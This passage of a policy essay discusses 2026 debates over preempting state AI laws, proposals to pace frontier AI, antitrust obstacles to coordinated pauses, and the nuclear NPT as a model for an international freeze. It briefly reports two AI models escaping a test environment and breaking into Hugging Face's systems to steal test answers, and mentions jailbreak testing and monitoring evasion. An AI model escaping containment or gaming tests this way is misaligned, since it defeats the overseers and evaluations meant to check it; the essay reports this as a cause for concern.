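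The argument about small companies depends on compliance costs that do not shrink with the size of the business. If following one state's law costs $1 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $5 million and 0.01% for a company that takes in $10 billion. Following fifty incompatible laws would cost $50 million a year and put the start-up out of business. But if the laws are similar enough that each state after the first adds only $20,000, following all fifty would cost $1.98 million a year.

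A state can also exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold for its heaviest duties, though smaller companies that train very large models also have some duties. The start-up in the example would have no duties under either law. A company with revenue just over $500 million would spend about 0.4% of that revenue on compliance if all fifty states had similar laws, and 10% if the laws were incompatible.

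Blocking laws of this kind would therefore mostly save large companies money. That supports the opponents' charge that the ban would entrench these companies, and Broadband Breakfast reported that big technology companies pushed for it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argues that the largest firms want laws that are more permissive, not just clearer.

But neither state had enacted its law when the House voted, and most of the laws that Public Citizen counted did not concern frontier models. A $500 million threshold in a law about catastrophic risk does not help a small company that sells hiring software. Supporters of the ban have a better case against broad laws without exemptions than against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

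Revenue is also a rough guide to danger. A laboratory with no revenue could still train a very powerful model if it had raised $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act instead ties its duties to research and development spending, according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That test would cover the laboratory but still leave out most start-ups.

### Whether waiting would help Congress act

Obernolte hoped that Congress would pass a national law before the ban had run its full ten years, so that the ban could end early. Several Democrats doubted that Republicans wanted such a law. The Oregon school budgets suggest another reason for doubt, since the fallback affects what each side will accept. If Congress deadlocked during the ban, AI companies would face no new state rules, so they would have little reason to support a federal law that burdened them. Without the ban, a deadlock leaves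 them with a growing number of state laws, and they may accept quite demanding federal rules in exchange for a single standard.

Events after the Senate vote fit this account. In 2025 the companies' allies offered the states no federal rules in return for the ban. A year later, after California and New York had acted, the Obernolte–Trahan draft combined a three-year override of state laws with audits and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). AI had also become much more capable by then, which may have changed minds as much as the states' actions did.

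Pressure from the states does not always get Congress to act, though. States have been passing privacy laws for years, but Congress has failed to pass its own, partly because its members disagree about whether it should override state laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The June draft also changed what would happen if Congress failed to act again. The override of state laws would expire after three years, as would the powers of the federal centre overseeing the audits. Companies would then face state laws again, and supporters of regulation would lose federal oversight of the audits, so both sides would have a reason to negotiate.

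Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still said that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". He complained that the June draft would stop states from going beyond the federal rules. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act answers part of this objection by preserving state authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Carson's group considers the new bill an improvement but wants "critical changes", according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

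### Two defaults and the missing evidence

Each side treats its preferred default as the normal state of affairs. Trump's order describes state laws as obstacles to companies that "must be free to innovate". The opponents' memo describes the absence of those laws as immunity, as if companies had escaped the states' power to regulate them. Sunstein's point about the common law applies to the order, because a market governed by tort and contract already has legal rules about who pays for harm. State power over AI is not a natural default either, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and Congress can override many state laws whenever it has the votes.

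Better evidence on compliance costs would help more than either description. The most useful figure is how much more a company spends to follow a second state's law when it already follows one. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. If most differences are like this one, complying with several states' laws adds little cost. But if one state requires what another forbids, a company cannot comply with both.

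Researchers could also look for companies that keep their revenue just below $500 million to avoid the extra duties. Few AI developers are near that size, so finding out may take years. Researchers would also have to check whether large developers pass their costs on to the small firms that build on their models, because an exemption does not protect them from higher prices.

The House clause would have made it harder to weigh the benefits of state AI laws against their costs. It would have barred states from imposing documentation requirements on AI, probably including the incident reports that California now collects. After ten years, companies could have told Congress what the old state laws had cost them, but Congress would have had much less information about the harm those laws might have prevented. A federal reporting duty, like the one in the June 2026 draft, would let Congress gather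 that information while the states waited.

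## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI: effects on companies

In July 2026, while Congress was still considering whether to override state AI laws, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. They called this pacing, which means limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced, or "frontier", models improve.

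Pacing would delay more capable models until people can control them better. Meanwhile, companies would keep their current models, customers and computing capacity, which may benefit those already ahead. Some critics suspect this is why the leading companies want pacing. But whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on the rule, and why their executives support one is a separate question.

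### The July statement and Amodei's three steps

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but do not ask any company to slow down now. They are particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control them.

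Alarm had recently grown after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

An unofficial copy of the list of signatories, posted that day by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 included staff of smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

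In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
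3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

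### A freeze, a rate limit and a ceiling

Whether a company sacrifices its advantage depends on the baseline. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 10 points a quarter, while a follower's model scores 80 and gains 12. With no limits, the follower draws level after ten quarters. Here is where the two companies would stand after one year under different rules:

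| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 128 | 12 |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| No one may gain more than 5 points a quarter | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| No one may go above 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

Under the ceiling, the leader reaches 110 in the first quarter and has to stop. The follower catches up in the third.

If the baseline is today's 20-point gap, Amodei is right that a leader gives up nothing under a freeze or an equal rate limit. But if the baseline is what would have happened without the restriction, the leader ends the year 8 points further ahead, and the follower catches up in the fourteenth quarter instead of the tenth. A ceiling has the opposite effect, so whether "pacing" would entrench the leaders depends on which rule is meant.

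They also need to judge which company would improve faster without a slowdown. Recursive self-improvement might let the leader pull away, because a better model helps more in building the next one. If both companies improved by 10% a quarter, the leader would reach 146 after a year and the follower 117, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 29. A freeze would keep the gap at 20, leaving the leader 9 points less far ahead than it would otherwise have been. Recursive self-improvement is Amodei's main reason for slowing down, but it is also a reason to doubt that a slowdown would favour the leader.

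There is some evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal evidence and warned in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also covers only one company, and judging whether the leader is pulling away would require the same figures for its competitors.

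A higher capability score also doesn't guarantee a larger market share. Customers may not care about a 20-point gap if the weaker model does their work at a third of the price. Once models stop improving, buyers may become more sensitive to price, which would hurt a leader that charges extra for the best model.

### Choosing what to limit

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most detailed proposal for a limit so far. He suggested that companies adopt "common limits", measured mainly by pretraining loss, and commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some agreed standard.

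In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert this into perplexity:

- perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2, for example, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among roughly seven equally likely options. Lower figures are better.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

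OpenAI's models show that a model with a lower loss can be less capable. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

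The choice of measure could determine which company has to stop. A limit on loss would restrict a company that is good at pretraining much more than one that is good at reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so each has a reason to prefer a measure that suits it. The validity of Kaplan's comparison does not depend on his motives, but the comparison uses a score that Anthropic calculates, so it would be more persuasive if outsiders could repeat it.

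Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this worry in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that this model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z belonged. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing.

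Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

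*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions the problem that companies could also use a pause in pretraining to look for better ways to train models. If the two companies in the example kept up their research through a year's freeze and then applied everything they had learned at once, they would jump to 140 and 128, where they would have been without the freeze. The leader's extra advantage would disappear, and the world would have to cope with a year's progress in one step.

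### Smaller firms

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, September 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. A slowdown that bound only the largest companies would help the others catch up. The fear makes more sense if the rule also binds the others, or if complying costs them proportionately more.

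The obvious answer is to exempt smaller firms. Lawfare, a legal commentary site, notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should place fewer burdens on young companies that are not at the frontier. But an exemption helps only up to its threshold. Suppose a third company is at 40, gains 12 points a quarter and is exempt from the freeze until it reaches 80. It would get there within a year, a large improvement, but would then have to stop 20 points behind the leader. Raising the threshold to 100 would let it catch up, but would turn the freeze into a ceiling at the leader's present level.

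A more generous exemption also reduces the safety benefit. Small firms can do no harm by reaching a score of 80 if the purpose is to delay models above 100, but regulators can't observe a score before training begins, so they may have to use a cruder measure, such as the amount of computing. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. A small firm using such algorithms might stay under a computing threshold and still train the kind of model the slowdown was meant to delay.

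### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Sanders, who proposed the levy in shares, has also called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy a chance to catch up. Data centres are easy for regulators to see, but a moratorium would favour whoever already owns them.

In an invented example, AI chips rent for $2 an hour. Demand grows while a moratorium stops anyone from building more capacity, and the price rises to $3. A company that rents out 100,000 of its own chips all year earns an extra $876 million without doing anything new. A start-up that rents 10,000 of them pays an extra $87.6 million. Anyone who then bought a data centre would have a reason to oppose ending the moratorium, as with Tullock's taxi licences.

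The proposals would favour companies with plenty of data centres, even those with mediocre models. OpenAI and Anthropic have leased much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so higher rents could hurt them once their contracts expired.

Computing is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, in Kaplan's view, so a moratorium would probably slow progress somewhat. But it would not directly slow improvements in algorithms. It might transfer a great deal of money to the owners of existing data centres while slowing AI less than its supporters hope. A tax on the higher rents, or on the energy that data centres use, as Warren has proposed, could recover part of that money for the public.

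### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, arguing that they "all benefit Anthropic". Karpf believes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and that Amodei wants the government to make its competitors do the testing and auditing Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they ever hinder the company.

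Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Paying evaluators the same would solve that problem, but if the money came from Anthropic or its investors, the evaluators would depend on the company they were checking. Karpf thinks the arrangement would probably resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron's collapse.

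Amodei gave part of an answer when he asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. A government could also pay the evaluators itself, using a fee charged to the companies. Twenty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, a very small expense for a frontier company.

Independence also requires the freedom to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is an equally good reason for secrecy whether one wants to slow the race or protect a lead. A government supervisor who could see everything but publish little would at least not need the company's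 permission to act on the information.

Karpf accepts that Amodei sincerely fears the risks, but thinks commercial ambition matters more to him, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". O'Callahan (2026), who works at Google and signed the July statement, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it meant it. He suspects that people look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories really believed what they had signed.

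His testimony is some evidence about the people he knows, but it can't show what a slowdown would do to the market. A rule can protect a company or save lives whether the executive who proposed it was sincere or cynical, and the size of the risk doesn't depend on who profits from reducing it. Anthropic's potential gains are also weak evidence about Amodei's motives if a sincere person in his position would have made the same proposal.

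A company's motives are easier to judge from choices that a sincere company and a self-interested one would make differently. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its competitors had to is some evidence of sincerity, though the company gives up little by doing this and can change its mind. Accepting a ceiling that let its competitors catch up would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's position on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another model's output, is harder to interpret. Willison reports that in July, after declining to sign an open letter defending openly available models, the company called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". It gave security reasons and said it had never advocated a ban on open models. Whether or not those reasons were sincere, a crackdown that cut the follower's progress from 12 points a quarter to 8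 would make the leader's advantage grow by 2 points a quarter instead of shrinking by 2.

Measuring the market effects of a slowdown would require comparing prices, market shares and the number of new companies before and after it. This isn't possible yet because there has been no general slowdown. During the summer, the US government did hold back individual products. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Restricting only one company gives its competitors an opportunity, which may help explain why the companies would prefer a rule that binds them all.

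### Stopping alone

Experts told Nolan that no company, even one that thinks AI is dangerous, can credibly stop developing it alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. In the example, if the leader stops for one quarter and the follower does not, the gap falls from 20 points to 8. Even if the leader then resumes at its old speed, the follower catches up after five quarters instead of ten. If the leader stops for two quarters, the follower overtakes it.

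The blogger Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in a much-discussed post in the autumn of 2026. He used "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") to mean the view that companies worried about alignment should stop, and their employees should quit, whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument that a global pause would be best but probably will not happen, so the fallback is for the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe. Persuading them to stop would, on this argument, ruin the fallback. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this, but accepts that a global pause is unlikely and calls that Alexander's strongest point.

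Decker (2026) goes further in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

On this view, the incumbent's lead allows it to work on safety, which would be a good reason to protect the lead, but the time gained may be short. If the leader is 20 points ahead and a follower gains 12 points a quarter, the leader has five months for safety work before the follower reaches its present level. A full year would require a lead of 48 points. A company that follows this plan therefore has a reason to race harder first, and nothing makes it use the lead for safety work afterwards.

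Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this part of the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks it is in practice the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. If every company that considered itself the most careful tried to widen its lead, they would all go faster.

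Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to fit its own teams and moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If other companies do not follow, it resumes training.

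This limits the loss. Suppose the leader in the example tries such a pause for one quarter. It gives up 12 points of its lead, but its staff can spend the quarter earning more from the models it already sells. If the follower then joins the pause, the leader stays 8 points ahead. If not, the leader resumes development while it is still ahead. A company with a 5-point lead would fall behind if it tried the same pause.

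Alexander prefers agreements in which companies stop together. But Irving argues that a company is no more likely to promise to pause if others do than to simply pause. The promise commits it to act later on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. His own proposal has some of the same difficulty, since the company has to judge whether others have followed before it resumes. Such judgments can be awkward, as with OpenAI's pledge in its safety policy to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach may have met that standard. When Nolan wrote, OpenAI had restricted the unreleased model involved but had not confirmed whether the breach met it.

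Replying to Buterin, Alexander said that his first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. If both efforts failed, he would not ask the better side to "unilaterally surrender", just as he would not ask Ukraine to. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and suggests a different comparison, in which some Mexican drug cartels are building an army to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens builds another to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had defeated the cartels would be unlikely to reward the second army.

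The two comparisons differ mainly in whether both sides answer to a higher authority. Pace imagines a government that can stop both armies, while in Alexander's comparison Ukraine cannot call on anyone with that power over Russia. American AI companies have a government above them, so Pace's comparison fits them better, at least if that government is willing to act, while Alexander's better fits a race between states.

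### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Companies that would lose too much by stopping alone could agree to stop together. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might forbid such an agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by showing that they had good reasons. If two car makers agreed not to bring out better cars, customers would have to keep buying the old models and neither company would need to spend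 money to keep up with the other. An agreement not to develop or release better AI models has the same form.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions:

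- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. But a company that pauses alone achieves little.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court may treat it as a plain restriction of output.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still means that one company's failed test holds back another company's products.

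A pause works only if companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and punish defectors. Those same steps would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and triple damages. If a court found that a pause had cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe $3 billion. State attorneys general could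 sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by explaining when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, though he considers one unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds, each company would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the July statement and called for mandatory rules.

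A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem but not the market effects that antitrust law exists to prevent. A freeze ordered by Congress would preserve the leader's 20 points just as well as a private agreement would, and competitors would find it harder to challenge. But Congress could choose a rule that the leader would never have agreed to, such as a ceiling, and could make it expire on a set date unless members vote to renew it.

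Congress could also take back some of what a freeze gives the leading company. In the inherited house, charging the brother rent would remove his reason to prolong the argument. The equivalent here would be a tax on the extra profit a company makes because the freeze stops its competitors from catching up, but nobody could measure that profit reliably. Spending would be easier to measure. If a company had budgeted $8 billion to train its next model and a freeze forbade the training, the law could require it to spend part of that money on safety research and publish the results, so that its competitors could use them too.

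## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an AI freeze among states

Congress can order American companies to slow down, but it has no authority over Chinese ones. A slowdown that covered both would need an agreement between governments on what each country may keep and what the others may still build. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, has set those terms for nuclear weapons since 1970.

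### The 1967 cut-off

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, so every other country could join only as a non-nuclear state. A cut-off in January 1964 would have excluded China, which first tested a bomb that October, while one in January 1975 would have included India, which tested one in 1974.

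Non-nuclear states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors check their civilian facilities. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, gives these states two things in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises an exchange of technology. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and no inspector checks whether the nuclear states comply.

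The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1969). India abstained, according to the country-by-country list published by the IAEA, the agency that carries out the inspections.

India objected that the treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons while letting the others build more. China had also defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, so signing would have left India without a bomb of its own beside a nuclear neighbour. India never signed. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on civilian nuclear sales to countries outside the treaty. This gave India much of what the treaty offers non-nuclear states while letting it keep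 its weapons.

### How the treaty became permanent

The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Non-nuclear states held that majority, so in 1995 they could have chosen a short extension and made the next one depend on progress towards disarmament.

Instead they agreed to make the treaty permanent. According to America's Best History, a reference website, the same conference adopted a process for judging how well the treaty was working and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. States have not yet established that zone.

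Before the 1995 decision, the nuclear states needed other countries' votes to keep the treaty going. Now it continues by default unless members amend it, and any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment. A non-nuclear state can still threaten to leave, as North Korea did in 2003, but leaving is a drastic step for a country that mainly wants the nuclear states to keep a promise.

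Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the 2026 conference failed after four weeks. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, then declined to put the draft forward.

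The 11th NPT Review Conference, in 2026, was the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three failures to disputes over a single regional issue, although Viet said that more than one section of the 2026 draft had run into trouble. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that states were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

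When a review conference fails, the parties' obligations don't change. That suits a nuclear state that wants no new disarmament commitments, at least in the short run. But Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and if enough countries lost faith in the treaty and left it, the nuclear states would lose a good deal too.

### Better off and further behind

President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty isn't the only cause, because American alliances also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. Still, a country can more easily do without one when inspectors are also checking its neighbours.

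Who gained from this depends on the comparison. The figures below are invented scores for how secure two countries are, out of 100:

| Arrangement | Nuclear state | Non-nuclear state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, and many countries build bombs | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| The treaty without disarmament | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| The treaty followed by disarmament | 75 | 70 | 5 |

If the treaty is in force but the nuclear state does not disarm, the non-nuclear state has an absolute benefit of 15 points compared with no treaty. The nuclear state gains 25, so the non-nuclear state also has a relative loss of 10. Like Bob in the two-farmer example, a non-nuclear state can be better off and still object to how the gain was divided. It can believe both that it was right to sign and that the nuclear states still owe it disarmament.

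India might not have gained from signing even in absolute terms. If China was its main threat, signing would have removed India's best deterrent and left the threat in place. A country gains much more from the treaty when its rivals are also non-nuclear states.

Relative losses can also turn into absolute ones, because countries bargain with each other and sometimes fight. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state. Russia, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Nobody knows whether Ukraine could have kept and maintained the weapons, or whether they would have deterred Russia, but few governments would now see the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states as only a matter of prestige.

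### How far ahead the United States is

An AI freeze would also preserve a gap, but its size depends on what one measures.

The United States has a very large lead over China in chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), another analysis from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

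Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Huawei site, so counting only the chips inside China would badly understate what Chinese companies can use.

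The lead in models is much smaller. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones, and the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the lead at nine months in late November, up from between three and six. But according to Fortune (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that the top Chinese model had nearly caught up by March on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Users may not notice differences that matter greatly in research or hacking.

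So a freeze on chips would preserve a huge American advantage, and a freeze on models would preserve a modest one. As with companies, though, the gap might have grown without a freeze. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Compared with that forecast, stopping chip production everywhere at the end of 2026 would help China relative to the United States. A freeze on foreign rentals would hurt China, whose rented capacity ServerNews expects to almost triple.

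### Anthropic's argument for a democratic lead

Anthropic wants the gap in models to grow. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, restricting Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and cracking down on distillation.

Anthropic's main reason is political. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and those people can refuse, but powerful AI might do the work instead. Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance. It says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and exploits software flaws.

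Anthropic adds that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip precautions. As evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

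The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states without regard to how governments treat their citizens, and China qualified simply by exploding a bomb before the treaty's cutoff date. A rule that factored in this treatment might well be better than one based on a date.

Yet the argument does not justify a general American lead, because the case for keeping powerful AI from the Chinese Communist Party gives no reason for India or Brazil to go without it. "Democracies" in this context mostly means the United States and a handful of its companies. According to Carnegie Endowment figures, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

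Anthropic also thinks that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly calls for extending the lead to gain time and leverage, and for developing ways to verify agreements between governments that do not trust each other. A 24-month lead might make China more willing to sign an agreement, since a country that is far behind may accept worse terms, but it might also make the United States less interested in one. In Buchanan's example of two people who disarm, the stronger one offered a better division only after coming to fear a fight.

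### What China and other countries want

The third step towards pacing in Amodei's essay was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on remote access to foreign data centres.

Chinese officials reacted mainly to the restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, in response to American complaints about distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants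 China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

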